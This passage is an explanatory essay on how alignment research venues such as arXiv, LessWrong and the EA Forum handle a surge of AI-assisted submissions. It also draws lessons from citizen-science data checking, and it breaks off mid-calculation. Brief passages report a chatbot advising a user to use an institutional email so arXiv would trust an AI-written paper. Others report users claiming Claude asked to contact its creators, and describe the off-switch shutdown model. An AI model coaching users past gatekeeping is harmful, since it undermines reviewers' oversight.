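# Quality control when many AI-assisted newcomers contribute to alignment research

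## What must quality control do when contributors are many and their skill varies?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It draws on machine learning, mathematics, economics and philosophy. Much of it first appears as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some comes out as preprints, which are papers posted online before review, mostly on the server arXiv, and some goes to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. Some of it is code, such as a tool for looking inside a neural network or a test of whether a model deceives its users.

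Few people do alignment research, whether at AI companies, universities and nonprofits or on their own. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety, a wider category that includes alignment, at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. Anyone qualified to check a new piece of alignment research probably belongs to that group and has their own research to do.

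The off-switch game, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a good example of a contribution. A robot can take some action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot does not know U, the action's value to the person. Acting at once yields the expected value of U, and switching off yields zero. If the robot waits, and the person knows U and chooses well, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so the robot can expect the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. For example, if the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6.

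Anyone who has taken a course in probability can check that algebra. It is harder to judge whether it tells us much about real AI systems, because that depends on whether people choose well and whether a trained model would be uncertain in the right way, and judging those things requires knowing the field. An AI-assisted newcomer (someone without a track record in a field who uses AI for a substantial part of the research or writing) can now produce a similar-looking document, with definitions, a theorem and a worked example, in an afternoon.

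### Cheap to write, expensive to judge

To write something that passed for research, a person used to have to read the literature, learn the notation, run the experiment and write it all up. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text, can write prose, code and proofs. They speed up every step of this work and can do some steps alone. The reviewer's work has shrunk much less. A reviewer has to work out what the author claims, whether the evidence supports it and whether someone has already shown it. One wrong step anywhere invalidates a proof. An author who only wants a plausible paper can stop once the text looks right, leaving the reviewer to check whether it is. Reviewers can use AI too, but then someone has to decide whether to believe the AI's report.

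arXiv shows what follows. Before AI, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), in *arXiv Is Rate Limiting Submissions Because It Can't Keep up With AI Slop*, that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. LessWrong's moderators have had a surge of AI-written submissions as well.

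Quality control at conferences takes up reviewers' time. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 expert hours, at three reviews a paper and an assumed two hours a review, and that three-quarters of those hours went to papers the conference rejected.

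It is less certain how much of this growth is due to AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for statistical traces of LLM writing in the abstracts of about two million preprints. It compared authors before and after their first trace with similar authors who showed none. Output rose by about 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on the social-science server SSRN. But people are also more likely to have a paper flagged when they are writing more, and *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) warns that dating adoption this way can inflate the estimated gain. Growth in the number of authors also accounts for part of the rise in paper counts. However, the data stop in June 2024, before models could run much of a research project themselves, so the figures may well be too low for today's tools. *Large Language Models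 Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds only limited effects on science as a whole so far, but it measures things like the range of topics and the structure of papers, and a field's topics can stay the same even when its reviewers have more papers than they can handle.

### Effort and prose as signals

The effort of writing a paper had the useful side effect of making authors screen themselves. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) describes this with a simple model in which each author has a finished manuscript and a rough private sense of how good it is. Submitting it to a selective journal imposes a burden c, in delay and trouble, and acceptance brings a reward v. An author submits only if the chance of acceptance is at least c/v. If the reward is five times the burden, authors hold back papers with less than a 20% chance. If the burden halves, the threshold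 drops to 10%, so authors submit more long shots. In the model, c covers only submission, since the manuscript already exists, but someone deciding whether to write a paper faces the same tradeoff, and AI greatly reduces the effort of writing.

More submissions can then lead to still more. Editors must overwork their best reviewers or turn to weaker ones, so reviews get noisier. This gives weak papers a better chance, which attracts more of them. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this loop would continue until everyone submits everything.

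Self-screening also needs authors who can tell good work from bad. In the same model, journals gain from strict self-screening when authors know the quality of their papers well, and from looser screening when referees know it better. Newcomers who rely on AI for the parts they do not understand cannot easily judge the result, so even those willing to hold back a bad paper may not know they have written one.

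Fluent prose worked as a signal for a similar reason. Someone who could write precisely about a technical subject had usually spent years on it, so an editor in a hurry could learn something from the writing alone. It was never a very good signal, and it was unfair to people writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still works. They measured each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a proxy for quality. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without traces of LLM use, but a worse chance in LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

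This is a correlation, and the detector misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Still, an editor who trusts polished writing will now often be wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would put newcomers whose work is sound at a disadvantage.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the base rate

A false acceptance is unsound work that passes a check, and a false rejection is sound work that fails one. How far readers can trust the work a project accepts depends on how often its reviewers make each mistake and on the base rate, the share of submissions that are sound.

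As an illustration, suppose reviewers pass 90% of sound work and 10% of unsound work, and spend half an hour on each submission. Then suppose AI increases submissions tenfold but only doubles the amount of sound work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sound submissions | 20 | 40 |
| Base rate | 10% | 2% |
| Sound work accepted | 18 | 36 |
| Sound work rejected | 2 | 4 |
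| Unsound work accepted | 18 | 196 |
| Sound share of accepted work | 50% | about 16% |
| Reading time | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

An accepted piece now has about a one-in-six chance of being sound, even though the reviewers are exactly as good as before and the field produces twice as much sound work. Reviewers now spend about 28 hours reading for each sound piece, up from under six.

With a base rate of b, the sound share of accepted work is 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)). When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so accepting more of the sound work barely raises the share. Reviewers who passed all 40 sound papers would raise it only to 17%. To return the share to 50%, they would have to cut false acceptances from 10% of unsound work to under 2%.

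A second reading of the 232 accepted pieces would get there with less reviewing time, adding 116 hours. If the second reviewers have the same error rates as the first and judge independently, about 32 sound and 20 unsound pieces survive, a sound share of 62%, but about four more sound pieces are wrongly rejected. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because reviewers can have correlated errors, which are mistakes they share because of a common source. Two reviewers who fall for the same kind of polished argument, or who consult the same LLM about the paper, will accept many of the same bad papers.

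Peer review is noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers, and both times the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simulation to those experiments. In the simulation, a paper from the bottom half of submissions gets in only 5% of the time, but there are so many of these papers that they make up about a tenth of those accepted. Papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% are rejected about a quarter of the time. The simulation defines quality as whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, so a flaw that every reviewer overlooks does not count against a paper. The true rate of false acceptance could therefore be higher. Alignment research has more room for flaws that reviewers all miss, because many of its claims have no agreed test.

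### Four points at which a project can act

A project can restrict who may contribute, prescribe what form a contribution takes, change how it checks the work, or correct errors after acceptance.

Restricting contributors is the quickest remedy, and many venues have adopted it. Since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. In October it limited everyone to two submissions a month. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on language processing, reports in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record. Submissions must now name a qualified person who will review for the venue and vouch for the paper, or go into a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

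The right restriction depends on who submits the excess papers. arXiv complains of a few people who submit a great deal, and its monthly cap is aimed at them. At ACL Rolling Review, most authors whose papers came without a reviewer had submitted only one, so a cap would hardly affect them. arXiv's total still kept rising after the cap, to a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though October is a day longer than September and one month is too little to judge by. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects to the whole approach because it limits how much science enters the record to what volunteer moderators have time to handle.

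Restricting contributors raises the share of good work only if the people kept out do worse work. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's new rule, which limits authors who have never published at a major venue. In the simulation, the rule blocked under 4% of papers and did not improve the quality of those accepted. Authors in their first cycle led 76% of the blocked papers, though they made up only 29% of the pool. But the simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. If many of them submit AI-written work they cannot judge, the rule would be better at selecting good papers.

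Rules about form move some of the work from reviewers to authors. arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, asks for a theorem, a formal framework, an analysed protocol or an argument "precise enough to be wrong" (*The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*), so that reviewers have something definite to challenge. It also asks authors to post a preprint first, usually on arXiv or a similar server, so arXiv's rules for newcomers can affect who reaches the journal.

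Changes to checking affect which submissions reviewers spend their hours on. Many journals start with a desk review, in which an editor reads a submission before outside reviewers see it. The design that Arbuzov and colleagues favour adds more screening. An AI screens out papers that are not ready, authors rank one another's short summaries, and only 300 of every 1,000 papers get a full reading. In simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six and selects papers better, but the result depends on ranking summaries being about as reliable as a full review, which nobody has measured.

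Some errors will get past any quality control, and someone then has to find and report them. The Alignment Journal invites counterexamples to published results and refutations of them. arXiv imposes a one-year ban on people who submit careless AI-generated papers, which may deter further submissions but doesn't help readers who have already relied on such a paper. A project can tolerate more false acceptances if its members keep rereading accepted work and can withdraw it easily. But the field has only a few hundred people, who are already short of time to review new papers, so it is unclear who would do the rereading.

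## What has reached alignment's forums, and how have they responded?

On LessWrong, a moderator reads each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The team lists what it rejects in a public log, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the log is public so that anyone can search it for good work rejected by mistake. Moderators see firsthand what AI-assisted newcomers submit, and some have described it publicly.

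### From awakened chatbots to plausible experiments

In mid-2025 a moderator reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were posting that they had been talking to an LLM and believed they had discovered some emergent process in it. The posts generally looked AI-written. The evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had led the model into playing an AI that was becoming aware.

A colleague's table showed about eight rejected posts a day in the most recent month, up from less than one a day previously. The moderator's figure was higher partly because the table left out comments. The team rejected about 80 comments that month, which brings the total to nearly 11 rejections a day. The moderator's figure was also an impression, based on a morning queue that usually held about 30 new users and sometimes 60. The moderator thought the team rejected more than half of them for AI writing, but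 admitted that this may have lumped different groups of users together. The team also tended to put off reviewing the queue, so one morning's queue could hold several days' arrivals. Eight months later, the same moderator recalled the figure as 15 to 20 instead. The table is the better guide, and it still shows at least an eightfold rise in rejected posts.

Chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. In an informal 20-minute check, a LessWrong user asked several of them, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, where to post this kind of discovery. All of them suggested LessWrong, and ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* (Singh, 2025) describes a similar case seen by arXiv's founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg. On a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced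 a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. It also advised registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated affiliation as a sign of credibility.

So the number of such posts at a venue depends partly on how often chatbots recommend it. That makes the number weak evidence of how many of the venue's regular readers have lost their judgment to AI, as a LessWrong moderator pointed out to a user who had used it that way. Publicising a venue's rules may also be an easy way to reduce such posts. Singh expects chatbots' advice to change as arXiv publicises its rules, since their answers largely reflect the guidance they learned from.

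By early 2026 the awakening stories had become much rarer, and the moderators were getting posts that were harder to judge. A typical author had spent months working with ChatGPT on experiments in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They might have disabled part of a model to see whether some behaviour changed (an ablation). Often the author acknowledged that their degree was in another subject and said they had made a reasonable effort to check the work. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases, the moderators disagreed about whether the work was legitimate.

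That change probably matters more than the daily count. A moderator can recognise an awakening story from its opening paragraph, but few people can judge an ablation quickly. Judging one means asking whether disabling a random part of the network would have had the same effect, and whether we would learn anything new from the result if it were real.

Later in 2026 a moderator described another kind of submission. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude had told them it needed to speak to its creators, and asked for help publishing what it had written. The moderator was fairly confident this was role-play again, but thought a future model might really try to reach its developers. If moderators get used to rejecting these posts on sight, they could miss a real attempt.

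By then, software was making most of the rejections. A user who searched the public log in early 2026 found only about 12 manual rejections for AI writing in six months, and far more automatic ones. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February alone. Whether the forum rejects the right work now depends a good deal on what the software measures.

### What a journal found when it measured

Counts of rejections depend on how strict the moderators are, and LessWrong has no measure of the quality of what it rejects. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, editors' decisions provide such a measure. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors are all editors at the journal, analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. It scored each abstract with Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Pangram correctly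 scored nearly all abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT's release as human. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, high scores for the abstract generally went with high scores for the rest of the paper, though individual papers varied a lot.

The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, excluding the final December of each period. ChatGPT was already available in 2023, so the comparison may understate the rise. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, but AI-assisted ones rose by more. Abstracts also became harder to read, with longer words and more jargon.

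Heavily AI-written papers did badly with editors. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release. A journal usually invites a revision before it accepts a paper.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected at desk review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

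About a third of the bottom-row papers that went out to reviewers had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were recent. Excluding undecided papers barely changes the comparison, with 3.5% of the bottom row invited to revise, compared with 12.4% of the top row.

The editors probably did not know which papers were AI-written, and the gap remained when Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for readability, so the editors seem to have been reacting to the content. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and the editors' decision was no longer statistically significant. One explanation is that authors with weaker papers rely on AI more. Gartenberg and colleagues cannot separate this from an effect of the AI itself, and they note that the journal gets too many weak papers either way.

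The difference matters for anyone writing a rule, though. Requiring authors to write their own prose should improve the papers if AI is harming them. But if AI text is mainly a sign that an author is struggling, the rule helps only by discouraging such authors from submitting, and some of them will be newcomers with something to say. Gartenberg and colleagues report that newcomers to the field were among the most likely to write with AI, and that it did not help them get published.

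*Organization Science* coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, but some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A field of a few hundred researchers would struggle to double its volunteers.

### Preprint servers tighten entry

arXiv's moderators do not review papers in depth. Ginsparg calls what they do "career review", a quick look to see whether the author knows the field's literature and methods. It worked because people who did not know them usually gave themselves away early. Ginsparg told Singh that in an LLM-written paper the abstract and even individual paragraphs can look reasonable, and the missing steps show only when someone tries to follow the argument. arXiv's rejection rate, which had been low and stable, has climbed since 2023.

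In October 2025, Ginsparg attributed most of the surge to new submitters rather than to established authors lowering their standards. The endorsement rule that arXiv introduced three months later targeted newcomers, since a chatbot can tell a user to register with a university email address but cannot get an established author to vouch for the paper. Submissions still kept growing, and in October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two a month.

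Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), in the blog post *The arXiv limit*, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Someone with a chatbot can likewise multiply their allowance by having friends submit papers. Avasthi points out that rejected submissions count towards the total. One false rejection therefore uses up half the month's allowance for a fast, careful author.

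arXiv's one-year suspension is much more narrowly drawn. According to CERN Courier (2026), in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*, arXiv imposes it only on "incontrovertible evidence" of AI output that nobody checked. Examples are references to papers that do not exist, or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv, in a statement that 404 Media quotes, explains that if the authors did not check this output, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper. After the year is up, authors may have to get papers through peer review before arXiv will take them, typically three times.

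This penalty will punish few authors unfairly, but it catches only careless ones. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks that the references exist can still submit a worthless paper. The title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* sums up the experts' reaction. arXiv also uses software to flag suspect papers for a closer look, and the number it holds back has risen even faster than the number it rejects. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier that there are many possible tools. But testing and installing one takes a lot of work, and it soon goes out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

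SocArXiv, a smaller preprint server for the social sciences, tried restricting submissions by topic when it was receiving record numbers of them, many AI-generated. In November 2025 it stopped taking papers about AI models, tests of them and theories about AI's future, except for papers that had already passed peer review and some empirical research on AI's effects on society. Cohen, SocArXiv's director, explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (2026) that the pause, which lasted about three months, was meant to relieve the moderators, push authors towards other outlets and give SocArXiv time to write a policy.

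A rule about topic is quick to apply, because a moderator can often decide from the title. It made sense for SocArXiv, since AI was a popular subject for AI-written papers but only a small part of what the server is meant to publish. An alignment forum cannot copy it, because its good submissions are also about AI.

SocArXiv's permanent policy, published in March 2026, relies on human moderators. Cohen writes that they will not defer to automated systems or enter a technological arms race, and that they promise to try to be fair but not to be perfectly consistent. They are also happy for rejected papers to go to other outlets, such as aiXiv, a server that accepts papers written by LLMs. This limits SocArXiv's workload but leaves the checking to someone else. *Organization Science* has slight evidence that its rejected papers also move to other outlets. Of the papers it rejected, 1.9% of the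 heavily AI-written ones (only about eight papers) have appeared in other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8% of those with little AI writing.

### What LessWrong and the EA Forum require

LessWrong's first general rules on AI writing, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and included nothing they had not verified or did not understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited AI text could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

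Moderators can see a post's style but not how long its author spent on it or what the author checked, so in practice they relied mostly on the style rule. That rule amounted to a ban on AI prose, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. They admitted this in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the March 2026 post that replaced the policy.

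Under the new policy, AI output includes text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. Authors must put all of it in a marked block that names the model. The policy exempts computer code, text that an LLM only lightly edited, and facts and arguments that authors found with an LLM's help but wrote up themselves. An author can therefore have an LLM devise an experiment, run it and suggest what the results mean, and need no label if the author writes the text.

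To enforce this, LessWrong extended the detector that already screened new users' posts to established users' posts, and it automatically rejects any that score too high outside the marked blocks. The moderators also lowered the score that triggers rejection. Newcomers gained little from the blocks, because a first post that is mostly labelled AI text is still unlikely to be accepted.

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also publishes work on AI safety. It began by asking authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some authors added unnecessary notices when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming that they had edited it substantially and stood by it. Meanwhile, the moderators privately used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to settle doubtful cases and found it remarkably accurate.

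On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped self-disclosure and let Pangram assign the labels. A post now gets either no label or one marking it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing go unlabelled. Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds, and they can dispute it.

LessWrong and the EA Forum both rely on a detector. A wrong score on LessWrong keeps the post off the site unless the author gets a moderator to step in, while on the EA Forum the post still appears but loses some readers.

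The milder approach leaves more work to readers. After the labels were introduced, one daily reader of the EA Forum complained about the page that lists all new posts. It showed perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly long, single-vote posts by new users, but not the labels, so readers had to open a post to find out that it was AI-written. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but could not find them among the rest. The head of the forum's team replied that people use LLMs in very different ways, some of them good, and that the team preferred to move poor posts off the front page case by case.

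### Testimony, disclosure or merit

LessWrong's rule rests on a 2025 essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. The essay argues that when people read each other's words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them. On this view, LLM text, at least as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it, so it cannot serve as a person's statement and nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

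Many people would dispute the claim about LLMs, but the moderators think the conclusion holds without it, as long as someone other than the named author produced the text. For example, a reader might ask why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author might reread the sentence, find that the LLM chose the wording and realise that they are not confident of it at all. An LLM that only edits can have the same effect by adding a qualifier or swapping a word. For one moderator, it matters more that people who post a text imply that every sentence in it deserves a reader's attention.

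The argument applies less strongly to proofs, which readers can check without knowing who wrote them, than to claims about how much we can learn about real AI systems from a model like the off-switch game. Readers who cannot judge such a claim themselves have to rely on how sure the author is and why. If an LLM supplied the confident wording, those readers have been misled about the only evidence they had.

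Established authors objected to the new rule on labeling AI output. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose that keeps his voice, and then edits it. By his reading, the rule would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output. He wrote that he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere instead, because he expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written in a similar way.

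The moderators replied that they did not have tidied-up dictation in mind, and that Nanda's posts scored 0.0 on their detector anyway. They were less open to the suggestion that authors could declare that they stood behind a text as if they had written it. One moderator answered that new users attach such declarations to slop every day, and that many respected users also misjudge whether the declaration is true of their own posts. Authors can ask for an exemption before they publish. That can work for someone the moderators know, but a newcomer with the same habits and equally sound work has no reputation to support the request.

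The EA Forum holds that readers should decide. Some authors get their ideas across better with an LLM, and some readers do not mind. One user argued that votes can deal with quality but cannot show whose words a post contains, and that readers who want to hear from a person have a right to know. Labels seem a fair compromise if they are accurate and people see them before reading. But they do little to help anyone judge the research, because a partly AI-written post may be a researcher's dictated notes or a chatbot's invention.

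Other users want forums to judge work only on its merits. In early 2026, a LessWrong user argued for this using the example of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work. Someone who spends weeks guiding an AI to a good result has done the hard part, the user argued, but under LessWrong's rule they must then persuade people to read it despite a label it shares with the worst posts on the site. The people best at getting research out of AI may also not be well known enough to attract readers despite the label. On the EA Forum, a user who works more than 60 hours a week wrote that they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. They said the hostility to AI writing had made them post less.

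The usual reply to judging posts by merit is that a post is no longer evidence of effort, and a reader can now spend longer on it than its author did. One supporter of judging by merit answered that a post nobody can easily assess will do no harm, because it will get few votes and few people will see it. But the same will happen to a good post by an unknown author unless somebody takes the time to read it, and bad posts are taking up readers' time.

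LessWrong's moderators also doubted that the AI models of early 2026 could do alignment research at all, or at least do it so cheaply that having an expert check and write up the result would be a major expense. Models have improved a great deal since then. This part of the moderators' answer weakens as models improve, but people will still need to choose what to read first.

One user argued that whether AI wrote a post was the wrong thing to measure, and included a version of their own comment that an LLM had written in about a tenth of the time. Others found the LLM's version vague and less interesting. After rereading it carefully, the user agreed and concluded that heavy AI writing was a fair proxy for low quality for now, though they doubted this would last.

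### What a detector measures

AI-text detectors are more accurate than their reputation suggests. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent evaluation by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), who tested Pangram on samples written by four AI models. It missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of the AI texts, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000. Pangram itself reports a slightly higher error rate on human text, 1.6 in 1,000. Some earlier research found that detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language. Gartenberg and colleagues saw little sign of this in Pangram, which gave low scores to almost all abstracts from before ChatGPT, regardless of where their authors worked.

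At those rates, a forum that received 500 human-written posts a month would wrongly flag fewer than one. LessWrong may wrongly flag more, because it lowered its threshold. The models in the evaluation are out of date, although Pangram updates its detector as new ones appear. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator thought that people would be unable to tell AI text from human text within months. More than a year later, the EA Forum's moderators were still impressed with Pangram. But they could only compare it with their own judgment, so they would not have noticed AI text that fooled both.

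These error rates are also meaningful only if each text is either human-written or AI-written. Many of the posts that moderators argue about are mixtures, and their scores depend on how much of the AI's wording remains. Nanda's posts scored zero despite substantial help from an LLM. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to write code for their analysis, outline sections and find better phrasing, and their article scored 8.8%, well within the human range. Pangram cannot detect whether AI was used in the research behind a text.

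The journal's own figures show roughly how well a detector would filter for quality. If *Organization Science* had automatically rejected every abstract with a score of 30% or more, it would have removed a quarter of its submissions. But it would have caught only a third of the papers that its editors rejected at desk review, and lost 11% of the papers that they invited authors to revise. A threshold of 70% would have lost only 3% of those, but caught just 15% of the desk rejections. More than half of the papers that failed desk review had little or no AI writing. Even a detector that never made a mistake about authorship would give these results, because people write plenty of weak papers without AI.

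Another reason Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection is that authors would learn to game it. They would rather have editors use the score to decide which papers need a closer look before going to reviewers. Ginsparg has been building detectors for arXiv for a similar purpose. LessWrong has gone further than either of them, but its aim is partly to keep posts honest as testimony, and a measure of wording is better suited to that than to finding good research. The EA Forum's preview makes gaming easy, since an author can reword a draft until the label disappears without changing the research.

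Mistakes can also enter during AI-assisted research and reach readers in the author's own words. LessWrong's editors chose a post about solar storms for special recommendation; its author had used LLMs in the research. The errors came to light when a reader showed the post to an expert, who judged most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator who had defended the choice then tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than it should have, but still thought its main point was sound. The March 2026 policy would not have required a label for that use of LLMs.

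## How did citizen science get reliable data from untrained volunteers?

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or sort the data. Long before LLMs, its organisers had a problem much like the forums', with thousands of mostly untrained strangers contributing and a few experts who could not look at everything. But an ecologist with a million photographs has the advantage of wanting to know the same thing about each one, such as which animal is in it, whereas a LessWrong moderator reads a different argument in every post.

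Volunteers typically name species with 70–95% accuracy, according to *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field's methods. Professionals make mistakes too. In one aerial survey in Alaska, experienced observers recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there, even in ideal conditions. Accuracy depends heavily on how hard the question is. Volunteers in a survey of street trees got the genus right 94% of the time but the species only 79%, so an organiser can sometimes get better data by asking for less detail.

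### Many answers to one small question

Between 2010 and 2013, 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park took 1.2 million sets of pictures, each covering about a second. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues put the pictures on a website and asked the public to sort them, as they describe in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (2015). About 28,000 registered volunteers and 40,000 unregistered ones gave 10.8 million answers. The volunteers found animals in 322,653 sets. In the rest, heat or moving vegetation had set off the camera.

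Volunteers took a short tutorial but no test. For each picture, they chose from a list of 48 species and species groups, then counted the animals and noted what they were doing. Someone who did not recognise an animal could narrow the list by the shape of its horns or the pattern of its coat. Because everyone chose from the same list, software could compare the answers without anyone interpreting them.

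The list had no "I don't know" option because students in an early trial had used it too often. A wrong guess can still be informative, since a person who confuses two kinds of antelope has ruled out a lion.

Several volunteers judged each picture separately. The site stopped showing a picture once the first five people saw nothing in it, ten people in all had seen nothing, ten had named the same species, or 25 had named any species. Volunteers classified pictures faster than the cameras took them, and the site also reused pictures in classrooms, so the typical picture of an animal got 27 answers.

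The team then combined those 27 answers into one, a step called aggregation. They used a plurality rule, in which the species with the most votes wins even without a majority. If seven people said wildebeest, five said buffalo and three said topi (another antelope), the team would record the animal as a wildebeest.

### How good was the crowd?

The team measured the crowd's accuracy against a gold standard, a set of pictures that experts had already labeled. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) used 3,829 pictures chosen at random. The crowd and the experts agreed on 3,750, or 97.9%. The experts called another 29 impossible to identify, and the crowd could not get these right because the site gave volunteers no way to mark a picture as unidentifiable.

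A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, and a single expert 96.6%. Experts get tired clicking through hundreds of pictures, and they miss animals or choose the wrong name. The crowd's lead over experts is too small to rely on. On a somewhat larger set of pictures, the 2015 paper puts the crowd's accuracy at 96.6%, the same as the single expert's.

The gold standard also depended partly on the crowd. Usually one expert looked at a picture, and two of the researchers re-examined it only if that expert had disagreed with the crowd or found the picture difficult. If an expert and the crowd made the same mistake, their answer went into the gold standard as correct, so the crowd's true error rate may be a little higher than 2%.

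Accuracy also varied widely by species. The crowd was right every time it named a giraffe (87 pictures) or a hippopotamus (28), but only 70% of the time for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, small insect-eating relatives of the hyena. In general, the crowd missed more of the rare species and reported more that were not there. Volunteers get little practice at recognising a rare animal, and people are especially keen to report one.

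The dataset is 98% right overall, but half of its aardwolf records are wrong. These errors barely affect the average because most pictures show common animals. An alignment forum that measured only its average accuracy could miss similar errors in the results that matter most, since those are likely to be unusual.

### Disagreement as a warning

Swanson and colleagues could tell which answers to distrust by how much volunteers disagreed. They used a standard measure called evenness:

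E = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

Here S is the number of species volunteers named, and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. The team sets E to 0 if everyone agrees, and E is 1 if the votes split equally. The wildebeest picture above, with its 7–5–3 split, scores 0.95. If 14 people had said wildebeest and one had said buffalo, it would score 0.35.

| Evenness | Crowd's answer was right |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 99.9% |
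| Below 0.5 | 99.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 85% |
| Above 0.75 | 71% |

An expert can therefore skip most of the pictures and look only at the disputed ones. Only 6% of pictures failed to get a majority for any species. Someone studying a rare animal should also check disputed pictures labeled as a species it resembles, because volunteers will have mislabeled some of the rare animals that way.

This second check catches a kind of error that many projects overlook. Some bird surveys ask experts to review only implausible reports, such as a sighting far outside a species' range, so the experts never see reports of rare birds mistakenly recorded as common ones. A moderator who rechecks only the surprising claims that passed will likewise miss good work that looked ordinary and was rejected.

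### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five volunteers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

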